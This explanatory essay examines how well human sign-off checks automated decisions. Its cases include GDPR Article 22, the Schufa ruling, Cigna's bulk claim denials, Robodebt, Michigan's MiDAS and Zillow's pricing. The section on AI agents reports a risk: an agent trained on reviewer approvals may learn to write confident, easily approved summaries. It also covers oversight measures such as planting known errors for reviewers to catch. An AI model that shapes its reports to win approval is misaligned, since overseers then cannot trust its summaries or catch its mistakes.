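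The weaker rule, for agencies and companies, is the one that spread. The EU's 1995 data-protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

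An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human reconsider the case. A human may therefore review a decision before it takes effect, only after a complaint, or never if nobody complains.

Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a bank could easily get around it by paying an employee to click "approve" on every refusal. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-impact cases, stress that officials keep their discretion.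 The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and European data-protection authorities have said that a token gesture or a rubber stamp doesn't count. Green found that none of the seven defines how much involvement is enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. The change would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it instead. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes the current article as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to abandon the ban.

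Member states resisted the change, and their first compromise text appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the European Parliament, where members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, still had no position. Negotiations can't begin until it has one, so Article 22 keeps its original wording for now.

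### When a score counts as the decision

In the Schufa case, a bank refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked Schufa to explain the credit score. Schufa described its method in general terms but treated how much weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank did not know how Schufa had calculated the score, so if Schufa was right, nobody owed the applicant a full explanation.

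In December 2023 the European Court of Justice rejected this division of labor and treated the score itself as the decision. Its test was whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Schufa therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22, and it had to answer the applicant's questions about the logic behind the score.

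Suppose two banks buy the same scores from Schufa. One refuses every applicant below a cutoff. At the other, loan officers check the savings and salaries of low-scoring applicants and approve 40 percent of them. Schufa did the same calculation for both banks, but under the ruling it probably made a decision only for the first, so the legal status of its work depends on how its customers use it.

Schufa responded that most of its customers had told it the score was important but usually not decisive on its own. An applicant can't easily disprove that, because the best evidence would be each bank's approval rates at different scores, which only the bank has. This difficulty is the weakness in the ruling that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay.

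### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess job applicants and borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

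Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor software that refuses loans by itself, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this. The AI Act is stricter about identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. As a rule, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit software. For AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, as Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until the duties apply, a European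 lender's obligation to involve a person comes mainly from Article 22.

### Doctors who signed in bulk

Human sign-off can involve very little review, as it did at the American health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a Cigna program called PxDx in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The program compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, it sent the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny. Under insurance rules in many states, a doctor is expected to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

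Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials at once, without opening a file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the reviews took place after patients had received care. The time per case shows that the doctors could not have been checking the rule against the patients' records, so their authority over these claims was only formal and the software had the real authority. It doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple matching rule may be right most of the time.

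At five minutes per claim, a proper review of 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. An insurer that paid for this would lose much of what it had saved by using the software. A law that requires a signature but no minimum amount of review lets the insurer avoid that cost.

Police in London had a clearer reason to look carefully but still trusted the software too much. Green cites a study in which officers used live facial recognition to find wanted people in a crowd. The officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

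Other officials seem to keep more control. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) combined a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors with factual data on them to test whether automation changes how inspectors enforce rules. Inspectors whose work was more automated felt they had less discretion. They also leaned more toward both a strict, legal style of enforcement and an accommodating one, in which an inspector takes account of the circumstances. Feeling that they had less discretion did not explain either tendency. De Boer and Raaphorst reported no evidence that automation curtails inspectors' discretion in the way researchers often assume.

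These results concern how inspectors deal with the people and businesses they visit, not whether the inspectors corrected the software's mistakes. An inspector on site also sees things that no database contains, unlike a doctor reviewing a queue of claims on a screen.

### What happens when people overrule the software

If people do overrule the software, they may remove errors or add new ones. Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer reverses a share $k$ of its wrong decisions and a share $f$ of its right ones. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

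$$e(1-k) + (1-e)f$$

The review reduces errors only if $ek$ is greater than $(1-e)f$.

Take an invented reviewer who reverses half of the wrong decisions and 4 percent of the right ones.

| Software's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |

A reviewer whose overrides improve the decisions of poor software makes the decisions of good software worse. As software gets more accurate, the reviewer has to overrule it more selectively, even though there are fewer errors to learn from.

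*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) reports a result similar to the one in the second row of the table. The economists studied records of about 300,000 hires at 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs with high turnover. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available, and the economists counted how often managers did this.

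After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar pools of applicants. If these managers had mainly been using good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results.

Length of employment is a narrow measure, and a manager might accept a shorter stay from a better worker. But where the companies had productivity records, the economists found no sign of this tradeoff. The companies also hired many people for similar jobs, so the test could be based on many past cases. A manager's judgment may be more useful when hiring a head of research.

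Judges often overrule software, and for varied reasons. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Sign-off kept authority with the judges, so the score changed little.

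Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient toward young defendants, whom the software rated as high risk. The judges were following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. They may have predicted reoffending well but given more weight to the defendants' age.

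An override in a case like this is a disagreement about the purpose of the decision, and settling such disagreements is one of the better reasons to have a judge. It isn't an error in the formula's sense, because the formula assumes that everyone agrees on the right answer. Some overrides are harder to defend. Green cites research in which judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

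### Can a sign-off rule protect bad software?

Green concludes from evidence of this kind that people can't reliably do what oversight rules require. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Explanations of the algorithm don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

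He then argues that such rules do harm because they make flawed software look acceptable. If an agency expects its staff to overrule a program often, it should improve the program or stop using it, but a promise of human oversight lets it avoid that choice.

His main example is a 2016 ruling about Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to consult them, as long as the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate.

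Sign-off can also shift blame. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators had been careless, but the chief also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. No one on the front line, including the investigators, had chosen to use it.

Green would require an agency to justify a program publicly before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to win approval through a democratic review. The main check would then be on the decision to delegate, and less would depend on each individual's sign-off.

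The evidence that oversight rules legitimize bad software is weaker than the evidence that people oversee it badly. Officials and courts do cite human review when they defend a program, but that doesn't show they would have rejected the program without an oversight rule. Without such a rule, some agencies might have used the same software with no human involvement, leaving their citizens no better off.

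### Conditions under which reviewers catch errors

Green acknowledges a counterexample, a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made the program display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared staff decisions when the score was right with those when it was wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

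The hotline staff could do this because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them a separate basis for thinking a score was too low or too high. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs and answer has to redo the calculation to find a mistake, and will often do it less well than the software.

Research on bail also suggests that outside information matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 percent, who did better, seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm did not have and to react less to especially striking events. An average over all the judges would have hidden this difference. A court could let only judges with a good record overrule the algorithm, though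 this would be hard to reconcile with judicial independence.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide and did not determine coverage. But employees who could lose their jobs for departing from the guide have a strong reason to follow it, whatever the patient's condition.

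Cigna's doctors had no time to review anything, and UnitedHealth's target penalized staff for disagreeing with the software, so neither case shows that a doctor with ten minutes, the patient's file and a secure job would have missed the errors. The hotline case suggests that experienced staff can catch some errors. Green accepts that better arrangements may help, such as having people record their own decision before they see the software's. But he doubts that training or design can solve the whole problem, and there is little evidence yet from ordinary workplaces that they can.

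### Choosing from the software's list

Most of these reviewers had a single proposal to accept or reject. When an AI system helps a manager with a less routine decision, it may also choose which options the manager sees. In the World Economic Forum opinion piece *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. The director makes the final choice, but the software has already determined which suppliers deserve attention.

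Suppose 20 suppliers could do the job and the software lists three. However carefully the director reviews the list, the director can choose the best supplier only if it is one of those three. If the software's criteria had nothing to do with the director's, the best supplier would make the list only 15 percent of the time. Real software will do better than chance, but when it does leave out the best supplier, the override rate won't reveal the problem, because the director may be satisfied with one of the three.

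Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that the company using the AI may not control how it ranks options. The supplier has trained the model toward values such as honesty and avoiding harm, and this training limits how far a customer's instructions can move its recommendations. Park measures the limit for a choice between two actions. If the model normally recommends one of them with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half, then turning the choice into a toss-up requires a shift of at least

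$$\kappa = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[4p_0(1-p_0)\right]$$

The quantity $\kappa$ is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It is about 0.5 when the model favors an action 90 percent of the time and about 1.6 when it does so 99 percent of the time, so a preference that looks only slightly stronger can be three times as hard to reverse.

Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama, one from before this training and one from after, on 20 business scenarios. The trained Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Park also asked the models to rank the interests of different groups, and found that the training had changed their rankings but had not made them neutral.

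Some rigidity is useful. A company should want its AI to refuse to recommend hiding a safety defect, however the manager words the request. Park's scenarios give the model two options, so they don't test which options it would propose on its own. But they do suggest that a manager who asks again with a better prompt may keep getting much the same answer. A manager who writes down a few options before consulting the AI can compare them with the ones it proposes.

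### Agents and the people who oversee them

AI agents make sign-off harder because they take many steps, often faster than a person can follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on what she called the ironies of automation. Operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when a rare emergency requires a person.

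For example, an employee who used to arrange a company's shipping might now approve an agent's plans for it. If most plans are fine, the employee may start to skim, and after a year may no longer know the carriers or their prices well enough to spot a bad plan. If the agent's developer treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a risk, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

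One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts them to authorize actions while a plan is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but they answer that a tired reviewer may not read them.

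Their position paper draws part of its evidence from personal accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, notes that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. The loss of skill is plausible, but nobody has established how quickly it happens or how much it matters for most office work.

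Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and assign approvals to people who don't benefit from them. They also suggest planting known errors among an agent's proposals to see whether the reviewer notices them. The results would help a company interpret a low override rate.

In an invented example, a company plants 100 errors among an agent's shipping plans, and the reviewer catches 30. Over the same period, the reviewer also catches 60 of the agent's own errors. If those are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the agent made about 200 errors and 140 got through. The company can then give the reviewer more time, or admit that the agent is making the decisions. If the agent's errors are subtler than the planted ones, more than 140 would have got through.

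## When decisions were taken back from software

A company whose reviewers miss most of an agent's mistakes could also stop using software for the decision the agent was making. Few organizations have done this publicly. Michigan did in 2015, Australia in 2019 and the American property company Zillow in 2021, each after its software made costly mistakes in thousands of cases.

### Robodebt in Australia

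Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office separately records what employers paid them over the year. When the two records disagreed, an official used to investigate and decide whether the person had been overpaid. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, officials fairly rarely spread a year's income evenly across the fortnights, and usually did so with the person's agreement.

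Software took over this work under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the software divided a person's annual income by 26, compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt if the two differed.

An invented benefit shows what goes wrong. It pays $550 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above $100 reduces it by 50 cents. Someone who earns $y$ in a fortnight should receive

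$$b(y) = \max\left(0,\ 550 - 0.5\max(0,\ y-100)\right)$$

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings and receives $550 each fortnight. The tax office's record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. That income would have entitled her to only $100 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

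The average would have been right if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but people usually claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, adds that the method worked badly for students because the tax and academic years start at different times.

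The law required the benefits agency to be satisfied that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which a yearly income total can't establish. Robodebt dropped this check and left recipients to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Rerunning the decision would not have exposed the problem, because the rule itself was wrong.

The error took years to surface officially, even though recipients were disputing their debts. Some recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest why. The commission wanted the appeals tribunal to publish its first rulings in important social security cases, and the agency to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention. A tribunal could therefore correct one person's debt without anyone questioning the method behind the others. The commission also wanted government lawyers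 to finish their draft advice or record why they had not. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful.

By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of about A$2,000 each. Some took out loans or used up their retirement savings to pay, and the Royal Commission heard of suicides linked to the debts. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth A$1.2 billion. In September 2026 Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, which covers how to treat payments from a later settlement.

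The government canceled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and officials again needed other evidence before claiming that someone owed money. The tax and benefit agencies were still exchanging data and matching records in 2023, and the Royal Commission recommended that the government get legal advice on whether the whole process was lawful.

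### MiDAS in Michigan

An unemployment agency that finds an overpayment has to decide whether the recipient made a mistake or committed fraud. The difference is intent, and it determines whether the recipient also has to pay a penalty. In Michigan, staff used to make this judgment.

The state had strong reasons to save money. Unemployment peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan STPP, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties. According to the trade publication Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007.

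The software compared records, and no one checked the results by asking the claimant what had happened. A mismatch can show that somebody received too much, but not that they lied.

Some of the mismatches weren't real either. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. For example, someone might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and claim benefits for the other seven. The average is about $462 a week over all 13 weeks, so the person appears to have worked while claiming.

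Local reporters and lawyers for the unemployed exposed the problem. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), state officials were still defending the software as a way to save money and catch fraud. The state unemployment agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases that month. The following April, a state audit found that the agency still needed to explain more clearly why it had accused people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

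The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed all the fraud findings from those 22 months that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
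| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The better-known figure, 93 percent, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. It appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the agency's director was still citing it seven years later.

Both figures cover only people the software accused, so they don't measure how much fraud it missed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases the person had received too much but had not meant to cheat. The software thus often identified overpayments correctly but was wrong about intent, the part of the decision that had required judgment.

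Adding a person may not solve the problem. Investigators took part in the cases in the second row, and the agency still reversed 44 percent of them. Partway through the review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72 percent of the reversals in this group came from averaged wages. An investigator who relied on the same misleading average as the software would tend to reach the same wrong answer. Comparing the two rows doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random.

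The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Some people had faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and those who sued waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

Since August 2015, the agency said, only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. It kept MiDAS for almost everything else.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow Offers, a business that Zillow started in 2018, bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Software estimated what each house was worth, whereas in an ordinary sale the owner and buyers settle the price. In early 2021 Zillow began to use its automated estimate as an opening cash offer on some houses. Staff still inspected houses before a purchase went through, so the software did not make the final decision on each one.

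This removed the check on price that other buyers normally provide. A seller who asks too much finds out when nobody bids, but Zillow committed its money first and found out months later whether it had paid the right price.

Buying many houses protects a company against some mistakes but not others. Let the error in the forecast for house $i$, as a share of its price, be $m + u_i$. The term $u_i$ is particular to the house, such as a damp basement, while $m$ is an error about the whole market. If the errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the average error over $n$ houses is

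$$\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}$$

Errors on individual houses tend to cancel out as the company buys more houses, but an error about the whole market does not. When Zillow closed the business, it planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021), an average of $400,000 each. If a typical error on a single house were 10 percent, the average over 7,000 houses would usually be off by only about 0.12 percent, or $3.3 million in total. A 5 percent error about the market would affect every house, as a repeated error does, and cost $140 million even if the program had no bug.

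Zillow's pricing errors may not have averaged zero across the houses it bought. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that overvalues their house than one that undervalues it, so a company that makes fair offers on average could still end up owning mostly houses it overpaid for.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, and lost about $304 million because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to get back, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In October it paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations. About two weeks later it announced it would close its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the announcement from Zillow Group (2021) that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than expected, and that growing further would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty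 of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company could not reliably predict prices six months or more ahead.

Zillow stopped buying houses altogether, so the decisions did not go back to its staff. It planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees. It continued to publish its automated estimates, which buyers and sellers are free to ignore.

### Who paid, and who could stop

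Zillow announced the closure 33 days after the end of the quarter in which it lost the money, while Robodebt lasted more than four years. One likely reason is that Zillow bore its own losses, whereas Robodebt's mistakes initially brought the government money. In the earlier cost test, $L$ is negative when a recipient pays a wrongly raised debt, until a court orders a refund.

The type of decision probably mattered too. Zillow could see its mistakes in resale prices, but a payment on a false debt looks much the same in the accounts as a payment on a real one. In Michigan, too, a penalty collected from an innocent person would have counted as a success against fraud.

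Zillow could also stop buying houses, which Barton said had served only a small portion of its customers. A benefits agency still has to decide who is entitled to benefits, so if it stops using software, it has to pay people to handle the same number of cases. This gives it a reason to take as little of the work back from software as possible.

Michigan's later history fits that description. MiDAS was still handling claims during the pandemic. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reported that a critic told state lawmakers it was the biggest barrier to getting benefits. State auditors found that between January 2020 and December 2022 the agency closed almost all of 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review. But it also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7 percent of them, partly through rules in MiDAS,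 according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had made no payments on nearly 80 percent of the roughly 800,000 investigations still open. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but an honest claimant could go without money for months while waiting for a decision.

In 2022 the agency began working with the consulting firm Deloitte on a $78 million replacement for MiDAS, according to a letter from its director, Dale (2023). The first part, for employers' taxes, went live on 23 February 2026, and MICPA's *MiUI Overview* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the target for benefits. MiDAS thus kept processing benefit claims for more than ten years after the agency stopped trusting it to identify fraud.

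### Australia after Robodebt

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions rather than an end to them. Under this framework, people could seek a review and read a plain explanation of how the process worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

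The government consulted the public on such a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) lists more than 40 submissions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that some decisions to suspend people's payments were still automated. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) criticized the software that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations, which had not been updated after the law changed. The agencies accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

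In March 2026 Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, published *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* for agencies. Under the note, a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and the law must name someone, by position, as ultimately responsible. The law usually does this with a clause that treats the computer's decision as that person's own, as many Australian laws already do. An agency that wants to automate a judgment, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts", should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. The note is a starting point for people preparing bills, not official policy.

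A rule requiring express legal authority for automated decisions would not by itself have prevented Robodebt, because social security law had allowed decisions by computer since 2001. The debts were unlawful because average income could not prove them, whether a person or a computer did the calculation. The rule does make legislators consider automation before it starts, though they have often approved clauses allowing it with little debate.

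### An aged-care tool that assessors can't overrule

In November 2025 Australia made it mandatory to use a new program, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person. An assessor visits the person and records their answers to a set of questions. Algorithms then determine the level of funding and how urgently the person needs it. The Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. It also shows why the government wanted a faster process. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

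Robodebt's software decided without anyone gathering evidence about the case, whereas here a trained assessor gathers the evidence face to face but cannot change the result. An assessor may record that a woman can dress herself and know that it takes her an hour and leaves her exhausted, but the exhaustion can affect the result only if one of the program's questions covers it.

Asking for a review may not help. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney explains that a reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same program. This can take up to 90 days. A review can therefore correct a wrong answer to a question but not a bad rule.

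By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received a lower level of support. If assessments continued at their earlier rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1 percent of people assessed asked for a review. This low share is hard to interpret, as it was with the Danish debt deductions.

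The Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had met neither of the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but it wasn't clear that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

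The department defended standardization as a way to share limited funds consistently. It also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. The Ombudsman replied that these tested an earlier version under earlier legislation. The investigation is good evidence that assessors can't correct errors, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

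Several bodies have pushed to restore human authority. Senators from different parties passed a bill requiring the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment, but the lower house had not passed it by July. The Ombudsman wanted officials to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. In November a Senate committee also called for an override (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has offered a narrower measure, a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

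### Two plans for a general law

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill covering the whole federal government. It would require agencies to tell people when software had made a decision about them, and to let a person override high-risk decisions. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. According to the summary of the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* on the parliamentary site OPAX, the bill would also forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Chaney complained in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government's aged-care fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect", and did nothing to prevent the same problem in another agency.

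The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). In July it put the Attorney-General in charge of this work, one of five priorities for AI safety. The framework is still unfinished more than three years after the Royal Commission reported.

At the same time, the government has moved to automate more decisions that require judgment. Its 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Chaney's bill would generally rule this out, as German law does. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the disability bill would also make automated decisions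 harder to review.

### Do failures pull the boundary back?

These three cases support the reading that organizations learn from a public failure and give decisions back to people. Australia canceled the averaged debts, Michigan went back to having staff decide who had committed fraud, and Zillow left the business. In the two government cases, the software had been used to accuse people of owing money or cheating. Australia's law on veterans' claims likewise lets only a person reject a claim.

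On the other reading, a failure leads to new safeguards, but organizations keep delegating decisions to software. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* takes this view of Australia, where one program after another has passed part of its decision-making to a computer. The aged-care tool is strong evidence for this view because the government introduced it more than two years after the Royal Commission reported, without the explanations and open rules the commission had recommended.

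The second reading explains more of what happened in Australia and Michigan. A scandal makes errors more damaging for an agency, because courts and voters are watching, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases or the cost of having people decide them. The agency can drop the method that failed and still have those two reasons to automate the next decision. Safeguards also take longer to introduce than software. In Australia, even the right to overrule a plainly bad result has required an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate.

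A better test would be to compare the share of decisions that software made for Australian agencies before and after 2019, but the agencies disclose too little for that. When the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorized to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, and those four didn't clearly explain how.

The three cases are also a poor sample, because all three failures became public. Robodebt and MiDAS affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom found lawyers and reporters. Zillow had to publish its losses because it is publicly traded. A fault that costs 200 customers $30 each may never attract attention, and a private company that quietly turns off a bad pricing program has no reason to announce it. Public cases can't show whether such faults usually lead to a withdrawal, a repair or nothing.

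People's mistakes receive less of this scrutiny. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions that reached them on appeal. Appealed cases are more doubtful than average, so this isn't the agency's overall error rate. But returning a decision to staff replaces the software's error rate with the staff's, and Michigan measured the software's error rate only because of the scandal.

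## What organizations let AI agents decide in 2026

Nobody keeps a public register of the decisions that organizations have handed to AI agents. Some AI companies publish counts of what agents do on their systems, managers tell survey firms what they allow, and companies announce their own progress. The counts are the best evidence because managers may not know what their staff let agents do, but most of the counts concern software development.

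### A million actions by Claude

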